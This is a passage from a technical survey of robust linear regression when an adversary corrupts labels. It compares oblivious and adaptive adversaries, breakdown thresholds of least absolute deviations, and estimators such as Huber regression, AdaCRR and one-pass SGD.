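The two rates agree up to logarithmic factors, so where the theorem applies, knowing the noise can raise the best achievable error by at most those factors. They aren't negligible, since log(n/δ) is about 11.5 at n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, and the theorem also requires α to be below a constant divided by log n. But Dalalyan and Thompson say that the logarithms in the rate can be avoided, and the proof suggests that they come from the method. The proof allows for the largest of the n noise values, and for similarly extreme combinations of features. The largest noise value is the same whichever labels the adversary picks, so the bound holds even if the adversary picks them after seeing the noise.

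The comparison also needed a lower bound for an adversary who can corrupt only labels. Dalalyan and Thompson had cited Gao's lower bound for Huber contamination. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that this bound doesn't carry over, because the adversary in Huber contamination can also corrupt features. They prove a new lower bound under varying-rate contamination, which applies to Dalalyan and Thompson's adversary because that adversary is stronger than the varying-rate one.

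Dalalyan and Thompson's simulations can't show how much knowing the noise helps an adversary. With 1,000 points, 100 features and up to 25% of labels corrupted, the error grew in proportion to α, as the theory predicts. However, they added the same amount to every corrupted label, and an adversary who knew the noise would tailor the amount to each label's noise.

### What the features add

Suppose an adversary decides point by point whether to corrupt a label, after seeing that point's features and noise, but must corrupt the same fraction α at every value of the features. Diakonikolas and colleagues don't include this adversary among the seven models they compare, but their proof of consistency covers it. All the proof assumes about the corruption is that, at every feature value, it changes the probability of any event about the label by at most α. This still holds when the adversary sees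 the noise. The table shows what is possible with Gaussian features and a small fixed α.

| Choice of positions may depend on | Choice of labels may depend on | Consistent estimation possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Yes |
| Nothing | Features | Yes |
| Noise, at the same rate for all features | Features and noise | Yes |
| Features | Features | No |
| Features and noise | Features and noise | No |

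The answer changes only when the adversary can corrupt some feature values more often than others. An adversary that sees the features when it writes labels can use the rival-model attack, but this doesn't prevent consistency when α is small.

Points with large features carry the most information about w*, as record 5 did in the earlier example. If every point has the same chance of corruption, most of these points stay clean and the learner can rely on them, but an adversary who chooses points by their features can corrupt them all. With one Gaussian feature, a corruption rate of 1% is enough to overwrite every label with |x| above 2.58. The adversary can fix this rule before any data exist.

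## One estimator against all three: least absolute deviations

For least absolute deviations on noiseless data, the number of bad labels the method can tolerate can be determined exactly, and it depends on the adversary. Results on whether consistent estimation is possible don't give this number for a particular method. Comparing it across the three adversaries shows how much each piece of information helps the adversary.

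Least absolute deviations returns the w that minimises Σ|y_i − ⟨w, x_i⟩|. Karmalkar and Price (2019), in *Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse Noise via L1 Regression*, trace it to Boscovich and Laplace in the eighteenth century, which makes it older than least squares. A computer can find the minimum efficiently by linear programming, and the user has no parameters to tune. (With noisy labels it no longer recovers w* exactly, and Diakonikolas and colleagues put its error at order σ(√(d/n) + α) under uniform-rate contamination.)

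### When the true model gives the smallest sum

Suppose the adversary corrupts the labels at a set of positions S, so that y_i = ⟨w*, x_i⟩ + b_i on S and y_i = ⟨w*, x_i⟩ elsewhere. Start at w* and move the candidate a small distance t in some direction u. A clean point had no error before the move, and now has an error of t|⟨x_i, u⟩|. A corrupted point had an error of |b_i|, which changes by −t·sign(b_i)⟨x_i, u⟩ as long as t is small. The total therefore changes by

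t · ( Σ_{i∉S} |⟨x_i, u⟩| − Σ_{i∈S} sign(b_i)⟨x_i, u⟩ ).

If the bracket is negative for some u, moving that way lowers the total, and w* is not a minimiser. If it is never negative, w* is a minimiser, because the total is a convex function of w and can't start falling later along a line if it doesn't fall at first. Both u and −u have to pass this test, so the condition for w* to be a minimiser is

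|Σ_{i∈S} sign(b_i)⟨x_i, u⟩| ≤ Σ_{i∉S} |⟨x_i, u⟩| for every direction u.

When the inequality is strict for every non-zero u, w* is the only minimiser and the estimator recovers it exactly.

If we call |⟨x_i, u⟩| the weight of point i in direction u, the right-hand side is the total weight of the clean points. The left-hand side is the net weight of the corrupted points, since corruptions that pull the estimate towards u partly cancel those that pull it away.

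The condition depends only on the signs of the corruptions, not their sizes, so adding one to a label does as much to prevent exact recovery as adding a million. If exact recovery fails, size affects the error, and multiplying every b_i by 1,000 multiplies the error by 1,000. An adversary that can cause a nonzero error can therefore cause an error of any size, so exact recovery and bounded error fail at the same corruption rate.

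The adversary can raise the left-hand side in two ways. If it sees the features, it can give each b_i the same sign as ⟨x_i, u⟩, so that no terms cancel. The rival-model attack does this automatically, because its corruptions ⟨w̃ − w*, x_i⟩ equal ⟨x_i, u⟩ when u = w̃ − w*. If the adversary can also choose the positions, it can fill S with the points where |⟨x_i, u⟩| is largest.

Wang, Xu and Tang (2010), in *On the Performance of Sparse Recovery via ℓp-minimization (0≤p≤1)*, give an equivalent condition for compressed sensing, which recovers a vector with few non-zero entries from a small number of linear measurements. To see why the two problems are the same, let X be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors, and let A be a matrix whose rows span the space orthogonal to the columns of X. Then AX = 0, so multiplying the labels y by A removes w* and leaves the measurements Ay = Ab. Least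 absolute deviations amounts to finding, among all b that match these measurements, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

### Ten points and four corrupted labels

Take ten points with a single feature, x = 1, −2, 3, −4, …, 9, −10, and a true slope of 2. The clean labels are 2, −4, 6, −8, …, 18, −20, and the adversary may corrupt four of them.

With one feature, the weight of a point is |x|, and the ten weights sum to 55. Let P be the total weight of the corrupted points that pull the slope up and N the total weight of those that pull it down. The condition becomes |P − N| ≤ 55 − P − N, which holds exactly when P and N are both at most 27.5. The estimator fails only when the corrupted points pulling in one direction weigh 28 or more in total.

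First, suppose an oblivious adversary adds 1,000 to the labels at four random positions. This pulls the slope up where x is positive and down where x is negative. The five positive points have a total weight of 25, so they cannot reach 28. Four negative points reach it only if they are −4, −6, −8 and −10, which weigh exactly 28. The adversary therefore succeeds for only one of the 210 ways to choose four positions out of ten, and the estimate is then −98.

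A partially adaptive adversary has the same random positions, but it sees the features before it writes the labels. It chooses a rival slope of −1 and writes −x at each position, so all four points pull the estimated slope down. It succeeds, and the estimator returns exactly −1, whenever the four weights add up to at least 28, as they do for the features 1, −8, 9 and −10. This happens for 27 of the 210 position sets, or about 13%.

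A fully adaptive adversary picks the points 7, −8, 9 and −10, which weigh 34 in total, and always succeeds. It needs all four labels, because the three heaviest points weigh only 27.

The adversary that chooses which labels to corrupt, but not how to change them, also always succeeds here. For example, if it has to add 1,000 to each label it corrupts, it looks at the features and picks the one set of labels for which the attack works.

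With only ten points, luck plays a large part. If the same pattern continues to 100 points and the adversary corrupts 40, random positions almost always hold close to 40% of the total weight, so the rival model succeeds for fewer than 1 in 5,000 position sets. Adding 1,000 no longer works at any 40 positions, whether random or chosen, because the 40 heaviest negative points weigh 2,440 and the adversary needs more than 2,525. The fully adaptive adversary still always succeeds, because its 40 points weigh 3,220.

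### The limits for Gaussian features

Suppose the features are independent standard Gaussians and n is much larger than d. For any unit vector u, the projections ⟨x_i, u⟩ are also standard Gaussian, with mean absolute value √(2/π), about 0.80. Replacing the sums in the condition with their expected values gives the limiting corruption rate for each adversary.

**Amounts added blindly.** If the adversary fixes S and the amounts b_i before the features exist, the signs are independent of the projections, and the terms on the left mostly cancel. In any direction, the left-hand side is at most the length of the vector Σ_S sign(b_i)x_i, which is about √(αnd). The clean points' weight is about 0.80(1 − α)n, which exceeds this bound once n is larger than about 1.6·d/(1 − α)². With enough data, the estimator therefore tolerates any corruption rate below 1. For d = 10, it needs about 1,600 points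 when 90% of the labels are corrupt, and about 160,000 when 99% are.

If the adversary fixes S in advance but then labels those points with a rival model, the signs of the corruptions align and their effects add up instead of cancelling. The corrupted points have a total weight of about 0.80αn, and the clean points about 0.80(1 − α)n. The estimator therefore recovers w* when α is below 1/2, and no estimator has a higher threshold against this adversary.

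**Signs aligned at the heaviest positions.** A fully adaptive adversary picks a rival model and corrupts every point whose projection on u exceeds some cut-off t in absolute value. Writing φ for the standard Gaussian density, the integral of zφ(z) from t to infinity is φ(t), so the corrupted points hold this share of the total weight:

2φ(t) / 2φ(0) = e^(−t²/2).

The adversary needs a share of one half, which gives t = √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.177. The fraction of points beyond that cut-off is

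α = 2(1 − Φ(√(2 ln 2))) ≈ 0.239,

where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. Karmalkar and Price give the same formula. At this rate, the heaviest 23.9% of the points weigh as much as the other 76.1%. Even a smaller budget goes further when the adversary can aim it. The heaviest 10% of the points hold 26% of the weight, while a random 10% hold about 10%.

The condition also gives a limit for an adversary that must add a constant but may choose which labels to add it to. This adversary can use only the points on one side of zero, which hold about half of the total weight, so it has to corrupt nearly all of them, and its limit is 1/2.

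| Positions | Corruption | Success on 10 points, 4 corrupted | Success on 100 points, 40 corrupted | Tolerated rate, Gaussian features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000 added | 1 in 210 | Never | Any rate below 1 |
| Random | Rival model | 27 in 210 | Under 1 in 5,000 | Below 1/2 |
| Chosen | 1,000 added | Always | Never | Below 1/2 |
| Chosen | Rival model | Always | Always | Below 0.239 |

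Seeing the features before writing the corrupted labels lowers this estimator's limit from 1 to 1/2, and so does choosing which labels to corrupt. An adversary that can do both lowers it to 0.239.

### Which of these limits have published proofs

A full proof has to show that the condition holds for every direction u, and against a fully adaptive adversary also for every set S, which replacing sums by expected values does not do. The counts for the ten points and the limit of 1/2 for a constant added at chosen positions follow directly from the condition, but none of the papers discussed here states them. The other three limits appear in the literature.

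Researchers in compressed sensing distinguish the same three cases, without speaking of adversaries, as "weak", "sectional" and "strong" thresholds. In *Lifting ℓ1-optimization strong and sectional thresholds* (2013), the weak threshold applies when the positions and signs of the non-zero entries are fixed before the random matrix, the sectional threshold when only the positions are, and the strong threshold when neither is. These correspond respectively to blindly added amounts, the partially adaptive adversary and the fully adaptive one. Wang and colleagues give the thresholds as 1, 1/2 and 0.239 in the limit that corresponds to large n/d. They only indicate how to prove the sectional value, since the argument is similar to another proof in their paper.

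For blindly added amounts, Gao and Lafferty (2020) prove in *Model Repair* that recovery is exact when d/n is small compared with (1 − α)², up to a logarithmic factor. They apply this to repairing the corrupted parameters of a trained model without the original labels, so the parameters take the place of the labels in the regression. In simulations with 50 unknown coefficients, they estimate from a fitted curve that recovery fails at a corruption rate of about 92% with 10,000 corruptible values and about 49% with 278. The rough formula above gives 91% and 47%.

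Because of the factor (1 − α)², the estimator needs many samples when few labels are clean. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*, point out that about d/(1 − α) samples are enough in principle, given unlimited computing time. At 99% corruption, that is a hundred times fewer samples, ignoring constants. They also prove that a broad family of efficient algorithms can't avoid the quadratic dependence on 1/(1 − α).

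The limit of 0.239 first appeared in work on privacy. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar (2007) found it in *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding* for the same estimator, which they called "LP decoding". According to their abstract, the result "(oddly, but explicably)" refuted conclusions that others had drawn from experiments, probably because an experiment with random errors doesn't search for the worst positions. Wang and colleagues similarly observe that a simulation with a given error vector and a freshly drawn random matrix measures the weak threshold. A user who tests least absolute deviations on random corruptions may see it tolerate 80% corruption and wrongly conclude that it would also withstand an informed attacker.

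Karmalkar and Price later proved the limit with a better error bound. Their proof drops the signs altogether. If ŵ is the estimate, its total error is no larger than that of w*, and the triangle inequality then gives

Σ_{i∉S} |⟨x_i, ŵ − w*⟩| ≤ Σ_{i∈S} |⟨x_i, ŵ − w*⟩|.

So if ŵ differs from w*, there must be a set of αn points whose features' absolute inner products with ŵ − w* sum to at least as much as those of all the other points. For Gaussian features and α below 0.239 − δ, the probability of this vanishes once n exceeds a constant times d/δ². The guarantee is universal in the sense defined earlier, and it covers every choice of corruptions. Ignoring the signs doesn't weaken the result against an adversary that can align them, but a proof of this kind can't show that amounts chosen without seeing the data are less harmful.

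For corruption rates above 0.239, Karmalkar and Price give an easy attack in which the adversary replaces the labels that are largest in absolute value with 0. The new labels match the predictions of the rival model w̃ = 0. On noiseless data, the points with the largest labels are also those with the largest projections onto w*, in absolute value, so the adversary needs to see only the labels, not the features or w*.

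Karmalkar and Price tried this attack on 1,000 points with one feature and a true slope of 100. Least absolute deviations broke down at the predicted corruption rate. The hard-thresholding method of Bhatia and colleagues failed at a lower rate, though still well above the about 1.5% for which it has a guarantee. A third method, built to withstand corrupted features as well as labels, failed at the same rate as least absolute deviations, which they call curious and do not explain.

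For least absolute deviations, letting the adversary choose which labels to corrupt lowers the sharp limit on the tolerated rate from 50% to 23.9%, a factor of about two. The guarantees that Mukhoty and colleagues prove for SVAM differ by a factor of fifty. Much of that gap probably comes from the proof, although a comparison with a different estimator can't settle this.

### Two assumptions behind the limit of 1

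An oblivious adversary gets nowhere in the limit only if it adds its amounts and the features have mean zero.

The oblivious adversary, as defined earlier, replaces labels instead of adding to them. If it writes 0 at random positions, those labels match the predictions of w̃ = 0, so it carries out a rival-model attack without knowing anything. On the ten points it succeeds for 27 of the 210 position sets, just as the partially adaptive adversary does, and with Gaussian features the tolerated rate drops to 1/2 (unless w* is zero). A database that stores missing labels as 0 could do this by accident. Replacing labels with 1,000 is less harmful on the ten points, because 1,000 is far above every clean label and all four corruptions are therefore positive, as if the adversary had added a constant.

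The second assumption is that the features average to zero. This makes it harmless for the adversary to add 1,000 every time, even though median-type estimators seem to need errors that are as often positive as negative. Gao and Lafferty explain that when b is independent of x, the average of sign(b)·x is the average sign multiplied by the average feature vector. For centred features, this product is zero whatever the signs are.

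A regression with an intercept breaks this assumption, because the intercept is the coefficient of a feature that always equals 1. Suppose the other features are Gaussian and the adversary adds 1,000 to 60% of the labels. The estimated intercept is then 1,000 too high, because every point has weight 1 in the direction of the intercept and most of the labels are shifted up by 1,000. The slopes are still correct in this example. Recovering the intercept as well requires α below 1/2.

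### How the 0.239 depends on the features and the estimator

The fully adaptive limit depends on how unevenly the weight is spread over the points. With a single feature equal to ±1, all points weigh the same, so choosing which ones to corrupt doesn't help the adversary, and the limit is 1/2. A single feature spread evenly over an interval around zero gives 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%. A double-exponential feature, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, gives about 19%. In the model with uniform-rate contamination, where the adversary can't target the points with the most weight, Diakonikolas and colleagues find that heavier tails instead allow a faster minimax rate.

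With several features, the adversary can also choose the direction. Suppose there are two independent features, each equal to ±1. In the direction (1, 1), half the points have weight 0 and the rest have equal weight, so a quarter of the points hold half the weight. This lowers the limit from 1/2 to at most 1/4. Karmalkar and Price report that Dwork and colleagues proved that, for many such features, the limit is positive but strictly below 0.239.

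Pensia and colleagues restate Karmalkar and Price's result without assuming a particular distribution, for any features that meet a stability condition. Roughly, in every direction, the absolute projections of any αn points must sum to less than those of the remaining points, by a fixed margin.

Some other estimators have a fully adaptive limit above 0.239. Wang, Xu and Tang (2010), in *The Limits of Error Correction with lp Decoding*, study estimators that minimise Σ|y_i − ⟨w, x_i⟩|^p for p between 0 and 1. A smaller p reduces the influence of large errors, and so of heavy corrupted points. For Gaussian features, the fully adaptive limit rises from 0.239 at p = 1 to about 0.34 at p = 1/2, and approaches 1/2 as p goes to zero. However, the sum is not convex for p below 1, and Karmalkar and Price say that minimising it seems to be NP-hard in general.

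A smaller p also does worse when the positions and signs of the corruptions are fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues find a limit of 2/3 for every p below 1, compared with 1 for least absolute deviations, because the sizes of the corruptions matter when p is below 1. For any given alternative to w*, about half of the fixed signs move labels towards its predictions. An adversary that sees the features can make those labels fit the alternative exactly, and make the other corruptions so large that a small change in w hardly affects their loss. Then αn/2 points favour the alternative and (1 − α)n clean points favour w*, and these numbers are equal at α = 2/3. This adversary is not oblivious, since it sets the sizes after seeing the features, but against least absolute deviations it has no advantage over one that sets them blindly.

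## The oblivious adversary: recovery when most labels are corrupted

On noiseless data, least absolute deviations recovers w* at any corruption rate below 1 if the adversary adds its amounts without seeing the features. Noise in the clean labels rules out exact recovery, but consistent estimation is still possible. For standard Gaussian features, Diakonikolas and colleagues give the minimax rate as

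σ√(d/n) / (1 − α),

provided that √(d/n)/(1 − α) is small. Unlike the rate in Huber's model, this one has no separate σα term, so the error tends to zero for any fixed α below 1.

| Corruption rate | n/d = 10^4 | n/d = 10^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011σ | 0.00011σ |
| 0.9 | 0.1σ | 0.001σ |
| 0.99 | σ (too large for the formula to apply) | 0.01σ |

These figures leave out constant factors. At α = 0.1 in Huber's model, the same kind of calculation gives an error of 0.11σ, which falls only to 0.1001σ with ten thousand times more data. Against the oblivious adversary, the same increase in data makes the error a hundred times smaller.

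### Why blind errors cancel

Suppose there is one feature and no noise, and the candidate slope is too low. A point indicates that the slope should be raised if its residual (label minus prediction) and x have the same sign, and lowered if their signs differ. Clean points always give the correct direction. Corrupted points give it at least half the time if the amounts the adversary adds are as often positive as negative. *Distribution-Independent Regression for Generalized Linear Models with Oblivious Corruptions* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2023) uses this argument to show that the absolute loss points towards the true model.

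The share of correct votes is therefore at least 1 − α/2, which is 55% when the adversary corrupts 90% of the labels. At that share, the majority of 1,000 votes is wrong less than once in 1,000 times. At 99% corruption the share is 50.5%, and the same reliability requires about 100,000 votes. The number of points needed grows with 1/(1 − α)², as the rate implies.

Adding 1,000 every time is also harmless when the features are centred. d'Orsi and colleagues reduce this case to the symmetric one by multiplying both the features and the label of each point by a random sign. The flips leave the true model and the estimate unchanged, but make the errors equally likely to be positive or negative. If the features are symmetric around zero, the errors also stay independent of the features.

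In a finite sample, the contributions of the corrupted labels do not cancel exactly. At w*, the average of sign(ε_i + b_i)x_i is a random vector of length about √(d/n), which is the extra variance caused by oblivious corruption. An adversary that sees the features can choose the corruptions so that this average has length of order α, however large n is.

### A proof with the Huber loss

d'Orsi and colleagues prove the rate for Huber regression. Measured in units of σ, their version of the Huber loss charges a residual t the amount t²/2 if |t| is at most 2, and 2|t| − 2 otherwise. The proof compares the slope of the total loss at w* with its curvature there.

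The slope is the average of the features x_i, each multiplied by its label's total error ε_i + b_i, capped at ±2, so an error of a million counts as 2. The errors are independent of the features, so the terms point in unrelated directions and their average has length at most about 2√(d/n).

Only points with residuals between −2 and 2 add curvature, since the loss is linear elsewhere. Most clean points are in this range at w*, so the curvature is at least a constant times 1 − α. If a convex function has a small slope and enough curvature at w*, the distance from w* to its minimum is at most twice the slope divided by the curvature. Here that distance is at most √(d/n)/(1 − α), up to a constant.

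The curvature has to persist some distance from w*, which is hard to ensure because clean points leave the curved range as the candidate moves. d'Orsi and colleagues explain that an earlier analysis, by Tsakonas and co-authors in 2014, considered only candidates so close to w* that no clean point could leave. Those candidates lie within about 1/√d of w*, and keeping the error that small takes about d²/(1 − α)² samples. d'Orsi and colleagues allow some clean points to leave, as long as enough remain in every direction, and need only about d/(1 − α)² samples. With 100 features and 90% of labels corrupted, the requirement falls from a million samples to 10,000, ignoring constants.

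The proof works without Gaussian features, but only if the information about each coefficient is spread over many points. Suppose a yes-or-no feature equals 1 in only 20 records and 0 in the rest. At 99% corruption, the chance that the adversary happens to corrupt all 20 is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The data then contain no usable information about that coefficient, so no estimator can recover it. This can easily happen with rare categories in real data, even when n is very large.

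When only k of the d coefficients are non-zero, a penalty on the coefficients can reduce the number of samples needed. *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers* (2021) adds such penalties to the Huber loss and obtains consistent estimators with optimal error rates.

### Why no estimator avoids the factor 1/(1 − α)

The most harmful blind errors blend in with the noise rather than being enormous. The density of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ/(1 − α) is everywhere at least 1 − α times the density of the clean noise. An adversary that chooses the total error of each corrupted label can therefore draw these errors in proportion to the difference, so that all n errors together look like noise from the wider Gaussian. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* gives this construction, and d'Orsi and colleagues base their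 lower bound on the same idea. The learner then faces an ordinary regression with more noise, where no estimator can guarantee an error of smaller order than σ√(d/n)/(1 − α).

An adversary that must add its amounts to already noisy labels can do nearly as well by drawing them from the multiples of σ with bell-shaped weights. At α = 0.99, weights with a standard deviation of 40σ make the amount zero 1% of the time. The clean noise smooths out the gaps between the multiples, so the total is almost exactly Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 40σ.

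A learner who knew which labels were clean could discard the rest and run least squares, with an error of about σ√(d/((1 − α)n)). At 99% corruption and n/d = 10^8, this error is 0.001σ, compared with 0.01σ in the table. Losing 99% of the labels makes the error ten times larger than with clean data, and not knowing which labels are corrupted makes it another ten times larger.

### Adaptive hard thresholding

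Hard thresholding alternates between fitting the regression and discarding the points that fit worst. The 2015 method of Bhatia and colleagues always keeps the (1 − α)n points with the smallest residuals. Suggala and colleagues show how this can fail when most labels are corrupted. They take one Gaussian feature, a true slope of 0 and no noise, and increase 80% of the labels by 1. The method can then get stuck at wrong slopes, including one of about 0.8. Corrupted points with x near 1.25 have a label of 1, which is close to what a slope of 0.8 predicts, so the method keeps them. About two thirds of the points it keeps are corrupted, and refitting to them gives 0.8 again. In a simulation with a million points, the method failed from several starting slopes.

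Suggala and colleagues choose the cut-off from the data instead. Their algorithm, AdaCRR, works as follows.

1. Split the data at random into batches, and fit ordinary least squares to the first batch.
2. Take a new batch and compute its residuals from the current fit.
3. Divide the range of absolute residuals into intervals of equal width. The width is several times larger than the likely size of the noise plus the current fitting error.
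4. Starting from zero, find the first interval that contains few points. The permitted number falls with distance from zero, because a label with a larger error does more damage if the method keeps it.
5. Keep every point below this interval and discard every point above it. Inside the interval, compare each point with a cut-off near the middle, shifted by a separate small random amount for each point.
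6. Refit to the points kept, and return to step 2 with narrower intervals.

When a residual is far from the cut-off, the adversary's corruption b_i alone determines whether the point is kept, because the noise and the fitting error are too small to change the outcome. The adversary chose b_i without seeing the features, so this selection is unrelated to them, and any corrupted points that are kept add variance but no bias. Near the cut-off, the features can affect whether a point is kept, so choosing a sparse interval helps by keeping the number of such points small.

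The random shifts deal with the points that are left there. Suppose the noise is zero, the cut-off is exactly 50, many corrupted labels are exactly 50 too high, and the fitted slope is too low by a tiny amount δ. The residuals of these corrupted points are 50 + δx, so a sharp cut-off keeps those with negative x and discards those with positive x. The kept points pull the slope down, and this pull stays just as strong however small δ is. If the cut-off instead varies randomly by up to s either way, the sign of x changes a point's chance of being kept by only about δ|x|/s. The pull then shrinks with δ, so the next fit can be better than the last.

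With Gaussian features, Suggala and colleagues prove an error of order

(σ/(1 − α)) · √((d log² n + log³ n)/n)

for corruption rates up to 1 − c/log log n, where c is an unspecified constant. That limit approaches 1 very slowly. With a million points and c = 1 it would be 62%. They can raise it to 1 − c/log n, or 93% in the same example, by accepting a slightly larger error. The algorithm solves about log n least-squares problems, so its running time is nearly proportional to n. In their simulations it tolerated much more corruption than most earlier methods and ran up to 100 times faster than Huber regression. However, the user has to supply a rough value for σ, and Suggala and colleagues say it is unclear whether the data can provide one.

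The same method handles heavy-tailed noise with no adversary, if we count unusually large noise values as corruptions. Cauchy noise has no mean and infinite variance, but the error is still of order σ√(d/n) up to logarithmic factors, where σ is the scale of the Cauchy distribution.

### One pass of gradient descent

AdaCRR needs a large batch of data for each update. Pesme and Flammarion (2020), in *Online Robust Regression via SGD on the ℓ1 loss*, use each data point once, as it arrives, and then forget it. When point i arrives, their algorithm checks whether the label is above or below the current prediction and updates the estimate by

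w_i = w_(i−1) + (γ/√i) · sign(y_i − ⟨w_(i−1), x_i⟩) · x_i,

where γ sets the size of the steps. The output is the average of all the estimates so far. With a current slope of 1.5, a step size of 0.1 and a point at x = 2, the prediction is 3. A label of 4 raises the slope to 1.7, and so does a label of 10,000.

The user doesn't need to know σ or α. For Gaussian features and noise, the main term in the expected squared prediction error is of order σ²d/((1 − α̃)²n), where α̃ is the "effective" corruption rate

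α̃ = α · (1 − the average of exp(−b²/2σ²) over the corrupted labels).

Small corruptions have little effect on the error. If the adversary adds σ to 90% of the labels, α̃ is only 0.35, and the error is about 1.5 times what it would be without corruption. Adding 3σ instead raises α̃ to 0.89 and the error to about nine times its value without corruption. Corruptions much larger than 3σ all have almost the same effect, however large they are.

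General bounds for this kind of algorithm give a squared error that falls only as 1/√n, because the absolute loss has a sharp corner instead of a curved bottom. Pesme and Flammarion obtain 1/n because averaging over Gaussian noise rounds off the corner. Their bound has further terms of order 1/n, one of which grows with the fourth power of the distance between the starting point and w*. They believe the second power would be enough.

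In their experiments, a quarter of the labels had 1,000 added, another quarter about 32, and the remaining corrupted labels between 1 and 10. The algorithm almost matched a least-squares method that was given the list of points to discard. Gradient descent on the Huber loss did equally well when its threshold was well tuned. It was slow when the threshold was five times too small or too large, and also less accurate when it was too large. A version of AdaCRR that takes gradient steps was much slower, especially when the features had very different scales. With a fixed number of points and corruption rates of 80% or more, the one-pass method was about as accurate as AdaCRR and well-tuned Huber regression.

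### Adding to a label and replacing it

All of these results assume that the adversary's error is independent of the features. Even an adversary that replaces labels without seeing any data violates this assumption. If it overwrites the clean label with v_i, the error is b_i = v_i − ⟨w*, x_i⟩ − ε_i, which depends on the features through the erased label.

Writing 0 everywhere carries out the rival-model attack with w = 0, which is why least absolute deviations tolerated only rates below 1/2 in that case on noiseless data. With noise, the estimator is inconsistent at any α above zero. In the limit of infinite data, its estimate falls short of w* by a distance δ that satisfies

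δ/√(σ² + δ²) = α/(1 − α),

as long as w* is longer than δ. (The right-hand side is the pull of the zeros relative to that of the clean points.) At α = 0.1 the shortfall is 0.11σ, and at α = 0.4 it is 0.9σ. An adversary that added its amounts at α = 0.1 would cause an error of only about 0.0001σ at n/d = 10^8.

The data still determine w*, even when α is above 1/2. With centred features, labels that the adversary writes without seeing the data are uncorrelated with x, so they shrink the least-squares estimate without changing its direction. If the written values have finite variance, least squares converges to (1 − α)w*. For example, if the true slope is 2 and 60% of the labels are replaced with zeros, the estimate converges to 0.8, and a learner who knows α can divide by 0.4 to get 2. A learner who doesn't know α but has noiseless data can look for a non-zero multiple of the least-squares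 estimate that fits many labels exactly. If the adversary always writes 0, it is simpler to delete the examples labelled 0.

This reasoning depends on knowing that the adversary is oblivious. Suppose 60% of the labels are 0 and 40% follow y = 2x. An oblivious adversary can't have produced the second group, so the true slope is 2, but an adversary that sees the features could have, and then the true slope might be 0.

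Most consistency theorems for the oblivious adversary cover only corruption that is added to the labels. The rate σ√(d/n)/(1 − α) was therefore proved for added corruption, not for the definition by Mukhoty and colleagues, in which the adversary overwrites labels. Uniform-rate contamination includes blind replacement, so the results of Diakonikolas and colleagues imply consistency for small α, but their estimator is impractical to compute with many features. They also remark that the additive oblivious model has "quite restricted implications in practice". This criticism is reasonable because stuck sensors and default database values overwrite the true labels instead of adding to them.

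### Uncentred features and constant combinations

The argument that blind errors cancel also assumed that the features average to zero. *Robust Linear Regression for General Feature Distribution* (Norman, Weinberger and Levy, 2023) removes this assumption and shows that the outcome then depends on whether some weighted combination of the features is constant across all data points.

If every combination varies, a variant of gradient descent converges at a fast rate even if the features aren't centred. If some combination is constant and the features are centred, the constant is zero, so that combination doesn't affect any prediction, and the algorithm converges at a slower, standard rate. If the constant isn't zero, the adversary can make any learner's error arbitrarily large.

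A non-zero constant combination acts as an intercept. In the earlier example, the adversary added 1,000 to 60% of the labels. The data would look the same if the true intercept were 1,000 higher and the adversary had subtracted 1,000 from the other 40%, so no learner can tell the two cases apart. An adversary can use any number in place of 1,000.

Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues find that, even for models that pass the weighted sum through a non-decreasing function, the learner can identify the true predictions unless a wrong candidate's predictions differ from them by a nearly constant amount. In that case, their algorithm returns a list of models, at least one of which is accurate. The learner can also resolve the ambiguity if it knows what fraction of the errors are negative.

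For linear regression, a simple way to remove the intercept is to subtract the data points from one another in pairs. The differences x_i − x_j are always symmetric around zero, and a constant in the labels cancels. However, a difference is sure to be clean only if both of its points are, which at 90% corruption may be true of just 1% of the pairs.

### Fewer samples without noise, at a computational price

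Without noise, about d/(1 − α) samples are enough in principle, but the known efficient algorithms need about d/(1 − α)². The smaller number suffices because, although any d points have some model that fits them exactly, a fit to clearly more than d points is strong evidence that the model is w*. With d = 10 and 99% corruption, 2,000 samples contain about 20 clean points. A learner could fit every set of ten points and look for a model that also fits others, but there are about 3 × 10^26 such sets.

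The 2025 lower bound by Diakonikolas and colleagues applies to statistical query algorithms, which include many standard methods. These algorithms access the data only through averages of bounded functions, with errors like those of a finite sample. The adversary in the proof draws its amounts from values spaced evenly, roughly 1 − α apart, with bell-shaped weights. The amount is then exactly zero with probability about 1 − α, as the noiseless model requires. But the errors look like continuous Gaussian noise when an algorithm has access only to averages, and with real Gaussian noise the quadratic dependence is unavoidable.

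They prove that such an algorithm needs either more than polynomially many queries or averages as accurate as those from about √d/(1 − α)² samples. The bound grows with √d, but they conjecture that the correct dependence is linear in d, which known algorithms achieve. Some efficient procedures, such as Gaussian elimination, are not statistical query algorithms, so the result is evidence, but not proof, that efficient algorithms in general need this many samples.

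### Confidence intervals when the corruption rate is unknown

A user needs to know α to turn the rate into an error bar, but can't determine it from the data. An adversary can choose errors that look exactly like clean noise, so a data set with 30% corruption can be identical to one with none. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) solves this problem for a single coefficient.

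With one feature, the method computes the following quantity for each candidate slope w:

Z(w) = (1/n) Σ sign(x_i w − y_i) x_i.

At the true slope, Z has mean zero and, for a standard Gaussian feature, a standard deviation of about 1/√n, regardless of how many labels the adversary corrupts or by how much. The 95% interval consists of all slopes for which Z lies between −1.96/√n and 1.96/√n. It widens automatically as α grows, because Z changes more slowly with w when fewer labels are clean. With 10,000 points and large corruptions, the interval extends about 0.025σ on either side of the estimate when α = 0, and about 0.25σ when α = 0.9. Knowing α would shorten the interval by at most a constant factor.

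To estimate one of several coefficients, the method first removes the influence of the other features, using least squares for the clean features and Huber regression for the labels. It also replaces the sign function with a smooth curve, so that small errors in this first step have little effect. The theory requires n to be large compared with d²/(1 − α)⁴, which is 250,000 for d = 20 and α = 0.8. In simulations with 20 features, however, 1,000 points were enough for the method's intervals to contain the true coefficient at least 95% of the time at every corruption rate up to 80%.

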